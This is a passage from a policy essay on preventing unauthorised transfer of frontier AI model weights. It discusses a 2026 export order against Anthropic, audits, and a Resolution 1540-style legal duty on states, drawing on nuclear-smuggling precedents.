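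An order to Anthropic earlier that year shows how a control can go wrong. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Khawam writes that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. The department withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

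That order covered everyone who used the models, most of whom never receive the weights. A duty limited to organisations that hold a copy of the weights would apply to far fewer parties, and developers already know which organisations those are. Audits would still be expensive. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues did not place audits, confidential computing or secure hardware for weights among the six most cost-effective measures.

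### A legal duty on states

A developer's contract can't bind a government that decides to pass on its copy, and if an employee in another country sells a copy, the contract gives prosecutors no offence to charge. States would need a legal duty like the one in Resolution 1540. An AI version could require every state to criminalise unauthorised transfers of the most capable closed models and to protect any copies it holds. It should cover transfers to governments as well as to private groups, because all of Khan's known customers were states.

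Agreement would be difficult because the United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, and each might suspect that the rules would protect the other's lead. The duty would also have to distinguish between leaking a closed model and publishing an open one, which many developers do lawfully. In the United States, a licensing system could be challenged on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system anyway.

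Someone would also have to check whether states complied. BASIC's *Other unknown smuggling networks evidently exist* describes a proposal from the National Defense University in Washington to base cooperation against nuclear smuggling on Resolution 1540, with help from Interpol and the IAEA. No body comparable to the IAEA inspects AI developers, and a new one would need access to some of their most valuable secrets. Without inspectors, the duty would be useful mainly after a leak, when it would give police a crime to charge the middleman with, which Malaysia's police lacked in 2004.
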